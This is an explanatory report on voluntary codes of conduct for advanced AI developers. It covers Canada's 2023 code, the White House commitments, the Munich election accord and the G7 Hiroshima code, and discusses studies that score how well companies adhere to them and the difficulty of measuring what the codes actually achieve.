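# Voluntary codes of conduct for advanced AI developers and how companies respond to overlapping regulation

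## What voluntary AI codes are and how to tell whether they work

A voluntary AI code is a published set of commitments that an AI developer may accept or refuse, and the code itself sets no legal penalty for breaking them. Governments began collecting signatures for such codes in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The best-known codes apply to developers of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A company that publicly accepts a code, called a signatory, might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to publish a description of its limits. The European Union, California and New York have since passed binding laws on many of the same subjects, so a single safety test may now help a developer meet a G7 code, a European statute and a pledge made at the White House.

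Voluntary codes are much older than AI. Canada's industry ministry studied them in the 1990s, in trades from chemicals to clothing, and Industry Canada (1998) defined them as commitments that no legislation requires and that organisations make "to influence or control behaviour". An earlier research project at the ministry used a broader definition that counted technical standards, government guidelines and the policies of single firms as codes. A narrower definition is more useful for AI, because an outsider has to check each of those things in a different way.

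Guiding principles, such as the AI principles that OECD member governments adopted in 2019, set out aims like fairness and transparency but give an outsider little to check. A technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, describes a task or how to manage it in enough detail for an auditor to inspect the result. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. The most relevant company policy here is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, what results would trigger action, and what action it would take. Binding law applies whether or not the company agrees. Under New York's RAISE Act, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

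These categories overlap. The main promise in the code that developers signed at Seoul in 2024 was to write and publish a company policy. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but its purpose, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is to support compliance with the EU AI Act, which is law. Breaking a code can also have legal consequences. Industry Canada warned in 1998 of "regulatory or civil liability", and a public promise to customers or investors may fall under the ordinary rules against misleading them. The word "signatory" is also loose, because companies have not signed on to the G7 code in the way they signed some national ones, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

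### Timeline

Wang and colleagues record the three rounds of White House signatures, and Bengio and colleagues cover most of the international entries from 2024 and 2025.

- **July 2023:** Seven companies accept eight White House commitments; eight more follow in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- **September 2023:** Canada launches its voluntary code for generative AI.
- **October 2023:** The G7 governments publish the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
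- **May 2024:** Sixteen developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act, a binding law, enters into force, with its duties phased in over several years.
- **December 2024:** Seventeen Chinese companies make safety pledges through the AI Industry Alliance of China.
- **February 2025:** The OECD opens a reporting framework for the G7 code.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products.
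- **January 2026:** California's SB 53, a binding law on safety frameworks and incident reports, takes effect.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House.
- **January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect, by the account in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026); Chip Dispatch lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as starting the same year.

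### Canada's code of 2023

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, launched the Canadian code in Montréal on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect. *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (Government of Canada, 2023), the news release, presented it as "a critical bridge" to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that had been before Parliament since June 2022. Under the code's six principles, signatories agree to set up a process for managing risk, reduce dangers to safety, test for bias, publish information about their systems, have people monitor them, and check that the systems work properly and resist attack.

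The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes a code of eighteen measures that vary with the signatory's role. Developers build a system, while managers run it, watch for harmful uses and report incidents to the developer. The developer keeps a database of these incidents and issues updates. Systems open to the public are subject to further measures, including a third-party audit before release, watermarks on audio-visual content and a published description of the training data. The code does not cover narrow, low-risk tools such as grammar checkers.

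More than 30 organisations had signed the code by November 2024, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister's use in Parliament. It lists the payments company Mastercard, the telecoms company TELUS and Cohere among the signatories. Of these three, only Cohere is known chiefly for building language models, so the code is in large part for businesses that use AI. A later update to Werner's *Canadian Organizations Sign On to Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (2024) puts the total above 55 by mid-2025.

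Canada's voluntary code was meant as a stopgap until a bill became law, but it outlasted the bill, which never passed. *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, by the law firm MLT Aikins, explains that the prorogation of Parliament ahead of the 2025 election ended all unfinished legislation, including the bill.

### Why companies sign and why governments ask

Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes and the Consumer Interest* (1996) calls "voluntary" "something of a misnomer" because firms usually adopt a code under threat from a new law, a competitor or a consumer boycott. Its example is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which followed a series of disasters that had eroded public confidence and made tighter regulation more likely.

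Reputation is the motive AI developers show most often. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the White House signing of September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A good reputation can also help sales. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system must satisfy its own regulators and may well prefer a supplier that has signed a code. Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes* (1998), a guide for people drafting codes, lists attracting customers among the benefits of a good one.

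Signing can also give a company a say in later legislation. The Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry group, welcomed Canada's code as the start of "an ongoing conversation" about AI policy, and a company that helped shape the code can hope to see its wording in the statute. The code may instead keep a statute from being passed. The first limitation of codes listed in Industry Canada's 1996 paper is that they can block or delay laws that the public needs.

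It is hard to tell from a signature which of these motives a company had. After the 2026 accord, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, in Basu's account, treated the job as done. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a prominent advocate of slower development, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Voluntary codes let governments act quickly. Canada opened its consultation in early August 2023, heard from 92 respondents and had a code in force before the end of September. By then, its bill had spent fifteen months in Parliament and reached a committee. Governments also turn to codes when they lack the votes for a law, though this may not be the only reason. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), describes the White House accord as a stopgap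 while Congress is at an impasse, but adds that Trump opposes federal legislation. He might therefore have preferred the pledge even if he had the votes for a law.

*Contractual Aspects of Voluntary Codes* notes that a code can also cover a multinational company wherever it trades, whereas a regulation applies only within the jurisdiction that issued it. Within a country, the paper adds, a nationwide code avoids constitutional disputes over which level of government may legislate. Wang and colleagues see a benefit for companies too, since they can try different ways of meeting a commitment and keep one practice across several legal systems.

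Governments give up enforcement when they rely on voluntary measures, which carry no penalties and, Wang and colleagues note, often have no mechanism for monitoring. Industry Canada thought in 1996 that codes work best in a mature, stable industry with few firms of similar size, where there are sanctions for non-compliance and a credible threat of government action. Frontier AI has few firms and plenty of public pressure, but it is neither mature nor stable, and the threat of legislation has come and gone with each change of government. In a 1998 leaflet, the ministry added that a code on its own may be insufficient where a breach could harm health or safety, and most frontier AI codes address risks of that kind.

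### Disclosure, adherence and effect

A growing list of signatories does not prove that Canadian firms are committed to responsible AI, although the Canadian briefing note of 2024 treats it as proof. To find out whether a code works, one has to ask whether a company disclosed what it did, whether it did what the code says (adherence), and how its actions differ from what it would have done without the code (the code's effect).

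Whether a developer keeps its promises under a code, whether it discloses what it does, and whether the code changes its conduct are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. For example, developers might promise to red-team every new model, which means testing it by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. A developer that has red-teamed its models for years might sign, carry on as before and publish nothing. It would be adhering fully and disclosing nothing, and the code would have had no effect on it. Another developer that had never tested its models might promise two rounds of tests per model and complete only one. It would have broken its promise, but the code would still have improved its conduct.

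Nearly all the evidence on AI codes is based on public documents, because those are what outsiders can get. Relying on them can make a company look worse than it is. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories, a zero meant that they had not found sufficient public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. A company may have good reason not to reveal how it protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, or may lack the authority to reveal what it has told a government. Companies also take old pages down, or bury relevant documents several layers deep in a website.

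Companies can also overstate their compliance in the same documents. Wang and colleagues found companies judging for themselves that they had fulfilled commitments, in general terms and without proof. Salesforce, for example, said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws through its bug bounty, which pays people for finding them, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Audits could settle such cases, but Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised external audits exist for developers' safety frameworks. They still list how far companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence.

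### Estimating an effect

Even if we could see exactly how well each company followed a code, the code's effect would still be hard to see. To see why, suppose an inspector with full access scores two groups of companies on safety from 0 to 100, once before the code appears and once two years later.

| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60 | 75 | +15 |
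| Non-signatories | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Gap | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The usual way to estimate a code's effect is to subtract the change among companies that didn't sign from the change among those that did. For the companies in this table, that gives (75 − 60) − (55 − 40) = 0. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and researchers have used versions of it on codes in older industries. A government that wanted good news could still truthfully say that signatories score 20 points higher than other companies, or that they have improved by 15 points since they signed. Neither figure measures the code's effect, because the 20-point gap existed before anyone signed and the companies that didn't sign also improved by 15 points.

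The estimate of zero is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the code, and the table can't show whether they would have. If the signatories had already made the easy improvements, they might have gained only 5 points without the code, in which case it added 10 that the estimate missed. If they had been hiring safety staff fast, they might have gained 20, in which case the code reduced their gain by 5, perhaps because they came to treat its minimum as enough. The estimate is also wrong if the code changed the companies that refused to sign it. If non-signatories copied the signatories' tests to avoid losing customers, the code caused part of their 15-point gain, and the estimate of zero is too low.

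The 20-point gap in the first column illustrates self-selection, the tendency of companies that already behave well to be the ones that sign. Signing requires little change from them because they already do most of what the code asks. Self-selection may also have affected the White House commitments, where earlier signatories tended to score higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices fitted the commitments better from the outset. Codes can also attract companies that behave badly. Responsible Care grew out of disasters, and if the firms with the worst records are the most eager to sign, a plain comparison with everyone else will make a code that works appear to have no effect.

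For real AI codes, most of the data in the table is missing. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, which fills a single cell. A comparison group would be hard to assemble, because most of the leading American developers signed in the first round and the remaining companies are seldom similar to them. The "before" column is about as hard to fill, because the first attempt that Wang and colleagues know of to score major AI companies against a rubric dates from 2023, the year the codes began. They recommend that future codes require companies to publish, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment, including whether it differed from what they would have done anyway. A company's claim about what it would have done anyway would need checking against dated records from before it signed.

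## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had accepted a list of voluntary commitments on AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them on 12 September. Apple signed in July 2024, after announcing its AI product, Apple Intelligence.

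The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In short, the companies agreed to:

1. red-team new models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, self-replication and bias;
2. share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and each other;
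3. protect unreleased model weights against outside attackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
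8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a report on its new model, but it is much harder to judge whether the company has done enough about "protecting children", which is part of the seventh commitment. The administration put nobody in charge of checking. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

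The administration expected to supplement the commitments with government action soon. In its September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" and promised an executive order and work on legislation. In both versions of the text, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

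### Which models are covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under that threshold, a company that joined in September, such as Salesforce, could have released any number of models weaker than GPT-4 without having to test or report on them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so Salesforce would have to report as soon as it surpassed its previous best.

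Both versions leave it unclear what "current" means. If it means current at the date of signing, the commitments now cover nearly every important new model, since even small models outperform GPT-4. If the frontier moves as new models come out, the July version covers a new model only if it beats every other model in the world.

The September text is also softer in places. Companies need to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy laws and contracts. A new sentence in the preamble states that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI.

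### Scoring the signatories

Wang and colleagues scored each of the sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the commitments, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if material it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. The researchers read the companies' technical reports, policies and blog posts, then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, about each company and indicator, and reviewed the pages it linked to.

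Two of the researchers scored everything independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which seems generous for yes-or-no questions, since two people scoring by coin flip would agree about 50% of the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

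The indicator for external red-teaming shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised a "detailed" regime "drawing on independent domain experts". To get the point, a company had to describe an organised exercise devoted to external testing, explain what the testers did, and distinguish their work from internal testing. A bug bounty was not enough. Eight companies passed, including Anthropic, which had described its work with outside biosecurity experts. Cohere passed because it took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which another organisation ran. Salesforce reported two external exercises of its own but failed because it gave too little detail to show how structured they were.

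OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI got 37%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 52% according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, and 53% in another version of the paper. Averages for each commitment varied more widely:

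| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

Half the companies got full marks for watermarking by default because they make no models that produce audio or images. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

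The two figures for model weights differ because of how Palantir was scored. The company builds software around other companies' models and, as far as the researchers know, develops no frontier models itself, so the detailed table gives it all three points for protecting model weights. This brings the average to 23%. Changing those points to zeros lowers the average to 17% and raises the number of companies with no points from ten to eleven, which matches the abstract. Palantir has 14 points in the table, seven of them for commitments that did not apply to it. The paper's text puts its score at 37%, or 11 points.

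The 17% figure may make the companies look more careless than they are. Meta and Stability AI, which both scored zero, let anyone download the weights of their flagship models. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it applied to those models only before their release. Among companies that keep their weights secret, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with two out of three points each. Anthropic was the only company to publish evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats.

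All sixteen companies described what their models could do, as they would have to anyway to sell them. They also each got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, under agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list.

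The strictness of the scoring varied. Google got a point for reporting its model's limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got one for listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI got no point, although its report on the model o1 described several safety problems, because the researchers did not think the description of limitations was comprehensive. They found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, but noted in their entry on adversarial testing that Amazon reported using it. A difference of a few points would not change the overall picture, but it could easily change the order of companies in the middle of the table.

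### Silence and inaction

Some companies have since provided evidence on whether their zeros mean they did nothing or only that they did not report what they did. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, emailed signatories to ask how they had met their commitments, and later published the answers. Amazon (2025), Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI replied about the White House commitments. Microsoft wrote only about a separate accord on elections.

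Inflection, which had scored zero for protecting its model weights, said that it encrypted them and gave access only to authorised staff who had passed extra background checks. Stability AI had scored zero for internal red-teaming but said it had set up a programme in June 2024. Nobody verified either statement, but if they are true, several of the zeros were given because companies had not disclosed what they were doing.

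Other zero scores look deserved. Eighteen months after agreeing to have outside experts test its models, Inflection told the Brennan Center that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams". It also said it planned to publish regular reports on its systems' capabilities and limits, roughly what it had promised in 2023.

On rewards for reporting flaws, Palantir cited a bug bounty programme that it had started in 2019 and expanded in 2020. Wang and colleagues had given it no point because they found no mention of AI in the programme. Even if the programme covers AI, as Palantir's reply implies, it began years before the commitments and so is not evidence of their effect. The study can't separate such cases from real changes because its searches covered everything from the start of 2023, including what companies did before they signed.

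Wang and colleagues defend their reliance on published evidence by arguing that the promises were public, that the companies have advocated transparency, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They answer the worry that publishing security measures helps thieves by pointing out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably reveal as much without harm. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but the scores still do not measure how safely the companies behave.

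Wang and colleagues treat the sixth commitment as the only one that requires publication, but in the first commitment the companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports. A company that red-teams a covered model without disclosing it has therefore broken its commitment, although it could protect its model weights without disclosing that and still comply. This makes the average of 35% for red-teaming better evidence of poor adherence than the lower figure for model weights.

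High scores can also mislead. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, based on its 2023 announcement of a bug bounty. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news article written a year after the first companies signed, reported that this programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Unless OpenAI changed the rules later in 2024, either the article or the score is wrong. OpenAI's reply to the Brennan Center doesn't settle this, because it mentions only rewards of $200 to $20,000 for vulnerabilities in its "systems".

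OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming, based on its model o1. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the company had rushed internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. With yes-or-no scoring, a company would get the same mark for a week of testing as for six months.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. His judgement is compatible with the average of 52%, though it sounds much kinder, because the standards differed. Wang and colleagues wanted published evidence for each part of a promise, while Stein-Perlman read vague promises literally. Under a literal reading, even a bug bounty that leaves out many problems with models arguably complies.

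### Why early signatories scored higher

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Self-selection is a likelier explanation for the gap than the first group's two-month head start, which can't explain much because both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. Apple had only about five months, which partly excuses its score of 13%.

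The companies' scores split even more cleanly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six companies have the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. Inflection is the only July signatory that did not belong to the forum, and its score of 37% is below even the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that the date of signing matters less than the kind of company that signed.

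Part of the gap between members and non-members comes from the scoring. Forum membership alone earned a company one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those two points out of 30 are worth about 7 percentage points, or a fifth of the gap. Most of the rest could be because the members are big developers of frontier models, with safety staff and a habit of publishing long technical reports. They might have scored just as well if the White House had never asked them for commitments.

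### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

The Brennan Center asked companies about two pledges but published ratings for only one, an accord on AI and elections launched at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. CyberScoop counted 20 companies at the launch, and the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) lists 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They promised to develop tools for tracing AI-generated content, assess their models for risks to elections, and detect and respond to deceptive content on their platforms. They also promised to work with one another and outside experts, educate voters, and tell the public what they were doing. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that the accord's vague wording and lack of binding requirements had probably helped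 attract such a varied group.

Companies had three chances to report on their progress. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, they were invited to submit updates for publication on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center emailed them in December. Warner got some information from 85% of the companies, fewer than half posted an update on the website, and only twelve answered the Brennan Center. Companies evidently felt more pressure to answer a powerful senator than a non-profit. Across all three, they addressed an average of 66% of the eight commitments.

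The Brennan Center then rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met based on what each company said about it, taking every claim as true. The center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in an appendix that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings arose because a company had submitted no report. These ratings depend even more on disclosure than the White House scores do, because a company's published work counted only if the company described or linked to it in its reply.

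Google's two ratings for educating the public show how much a rating depended on what the company wrote. On the accord's website, Google said only that it supported "media literacy efforts", and the Brennan Center rated the commitment partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking, and got the top rating for the same commitment.

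Still, the accord's signatories had less excuse for silence than companies had under most of the White House commitments, because they had promised to be transparent with the public. A company that never reported its progress had neglected at least that promise. To check whether companies keep their other promises, the Brennan Center wants signatories of future accords to pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors.

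### More specific commitments

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for governments. Commitments should state a precise goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it. They should suit each company's role, so that a company without its own models does not have to promise to protect model weights. They should also let the public verify what companies have done.

If PBS was right that companies signed in Munich because the text was vague, the more exact text recommended here would probably attract fewer of them. That may be acceptable, because we learn little from sixteen signatures on a promise that each company interprets for itself.

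The White House had already moved some way in this direction in September 2024, when it obtained commitments from AI developers and data providers to combat image-based sexual abuse, such as fake nude pictures of real people. These dealt with a single kind of harm, and Wang and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations, in line with the different platforms they run. In 2023, by contrast, Meta, Palantir and Nvidia had all made essentially the same eight promises. But better wording doesn't guarantee better reporting. In its long reply to the Brennan Center, OpenAI said of the 2024 commitments only that it had joined other companies in taking "a variety of actions".

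### After the Biden administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The voluntary commitments were not part of that order, and Wang and colleagues report that they "were not undone". In a reply dated 28 January 2025, eight days after Biden left office, Amazon still acknowledged them and said it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". The September announcement is now in an archive of the Biden White House website, under a notice describing it as historical material "frozen in time".

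Whether the commitments still apply depends on which regulations count as covering "substantially the same issues", and the text does not specify a country or level of government. A company could argue that the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 has already replaced its promises on testing and reporting, or that only a federal law could replace them. Neither reading would matter much in practice, because the text does not assign anyone to decide. When the Trump administration wanted its own safety promises in September 2026, it asked companies to sign a new document.

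## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its company reports

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, discussed generative AI at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The talks that followed, called the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, three months after the first companies accepted the White House commitments. The code is much like those commitments, but the G7 did more to follow up. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published reports in which companies describe how they apply the code.

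### The principles and the eleven actions

The G7 published the code together with a set of guiding principles, and both use the same eleven headings. Under each heading, the principles state an aim in a few lines, and the code adds what a developer should do to meet it. For example, both call for testing before release, but only the code lists the dangers to test for.

The two texts also have different audiences. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted both as parts of a wider policy framework. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explain that the principles in this framework apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the code gives developers more detailed guidance. Under the code's eleven actions, developers should:

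1. test systems throughout their life, using outside experts as well as staff, and reduce the risks they find, which may include help with weapons or hacking, self-replication, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could harm an entire city;
2. watch for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, and encourage outsiders to report them, for example by offering prizes;
3. publish a report on each significant new release, covering its abilities, limits, suitable uses and test results;
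4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, academics and civil society;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy;
6. protect their systems, including model weights, against hackers, intruders and insiders;
7. develop watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated content, where technically feasible, and let users know when they are dealing with an AI system;
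8. give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them;
11. manage the quality of their training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Eight of these match the eight White House commitments of July 2023. The G7 added governance policies, technical standards and the protection of data. Like the White House commitments, the code leaves a lot to developers' judgement. It sets no threshold for how powerful a system must be to count as advanced, and developers can interpret its recurring phrase "as appropriate" however they like.

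### How the reporting works

In March 2024 the G7's ministers, meeting in Trento, promised to develop a way to monitor the code and asked the OECD for help. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Companies that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire are listed on a web page under the "HAIP Brand". This page is the closest thing the code has to a list of signatories, since companies do not sign the code itself.

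The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions in seven areas: identifying risks, managing risks and security, reporting on systems, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, research on safety, and benefits to society. Many questions had several parts. One on security covered cyberattacks, the protection of model weights, the handling of flaws, the frequency of reviews, and programmes for detecting insider threats.

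The seven areas also do not correspond one to one with the eleven actions. The first area alone covered actions 1, 4, 6 and 10, according to the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. A reader checking whether a company followed the code on security had to consult at least two parts of its report.

The OECD publishes the answers in full but does little to check them. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can remove a company from the HAIP Brand page if the company's conduct turns out not to match its report, but the OECD doesn't look for mismatches,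 so someone else would have to find them.

A company is eligible only if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also left out companies from 13 countries that had endorsed the Hiroshima process by joining its Friends Group, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the Friends Group, and 27 companies and international organisations in the Partners' Community, which helps those governments put the process into practice and encourages developers to report.

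The Friends Group has met in person twice and adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belongs to the Partners' Community. The group's long list of members shows that the code is popular with governments, but it is not evidence of what any developer does.

### Who reported in 2025

By the end of April 2025, two weeks after the deadline, the OECD had 19 reports. It had 24 by late November and 25 by the end of the year. The 25th came from the Indian IT company Infosys. Japanese organisations filed nine of the first 24 and American ones seven. Germany and Canada had two each, and Romania, Israel, South Korea and Denmark had one each. Eighteen of these 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten.

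The questionnaire was open to anyone who builds or uses AI systems, under a very broad definition, so respondents included telecoms operators, a German consultancy and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues list the length of each report. The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60, the longest being Microsoft's, and half had 17 or fewer. Japanese reports averaged 15 pages and American ones 28. Fayston's report, at 14 pages, was longer than Anthropic's. The report from TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, was 43 pages long, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

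Most of the leading Western developers reported, as the OECD's public list shows:

| Developer | First report | Pages | New report in 2026, by the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | 10 | Yes |
| Google | April 2025 | 28 | Yes |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 60 | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 30 | Yes |
| Amazon | October 2025 | 23 | No |
| Cohere | October 2026 | – | Yes |
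| Meta | None | – | No |
| Mistral AI | None | – | No |
| xAI | None | – | No |

The absence of Meta and the French developer Mistral AI is surprising because both belonged to the task force of 17 organisations that helped the OECD design the questionnaire. Fewer than half of the 17 reported in the first round. The rest already knew about the code, so lack of information can't explain why they didn't report, as it might for a small firm.

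Companies that had publicly promised to report were much more likely to do so. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that made this commitment at the launch in February 2025. Twelve reported by the end of April, and Amazon followed six months late.

### Three answers to one question

In the third question of the first area, the OECD asked companies to describe how they test, for example by red-teaming, whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. The answers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have very little in common.

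In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered with one sentence referring readers to the section on internal and external risk assessments in its Transparency Hub, a part of its website. More than 30 of its 39 answers consist only of such referrals. The company may well have published more about its tests than most of the others, but the OECD's copy of its report doesn't include any of it, and Anthropic can change the website whenever it likes. It has since done so, and readers who follow the 2025 report's referrals now find text written later. The current page, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, describes a framework for complying with California's SB 53, which did not take effect until January 2026.

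OpenAI gave the most specific answer of the three. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. They had access to successive versions over several months. OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI Safety Institutes and the non-profits METR and Apollo, so a reader could ask them about the tests.

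These figures measure the effort put into the tests, and the testers' findings appear only in OpenAI's other publications. The figures also leave out the company's own tests of GPT-4o, which the *Washington Post* had reported were rushed.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's testing procedures at length. People attack a system by hand, software then tries variations of their attacks on a larger scale, and other software measures how often the system produces harmful content. Product teams test most products themselves, but high-risk ones go to a red team that Microsoft set up in 2018 and that does not report to the product teams. The only figures in the description are evidence of a testing tool's popularity with other developers: over 2,000 GitHub users had starred the tool, which Microsoft had released to the public, and more than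 200 had copied it.

None of the three answers contains a failure rate or an example of a release that testing delayed. The next item was a yes-or-no question about whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks. All three companies answered yes, so their answers, though easy to compare, don't distinguish them.

### Plans, practices and missing numbers

Bogen and colleagues found the same weaknesses throughout the first round of reports. They read all 24 reports available by November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers along with developers, companies that use AI, and civil society groups. They concluded that most organisations described their governance without clearly separating what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Companies wrote about red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error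 rates or benchmark results.

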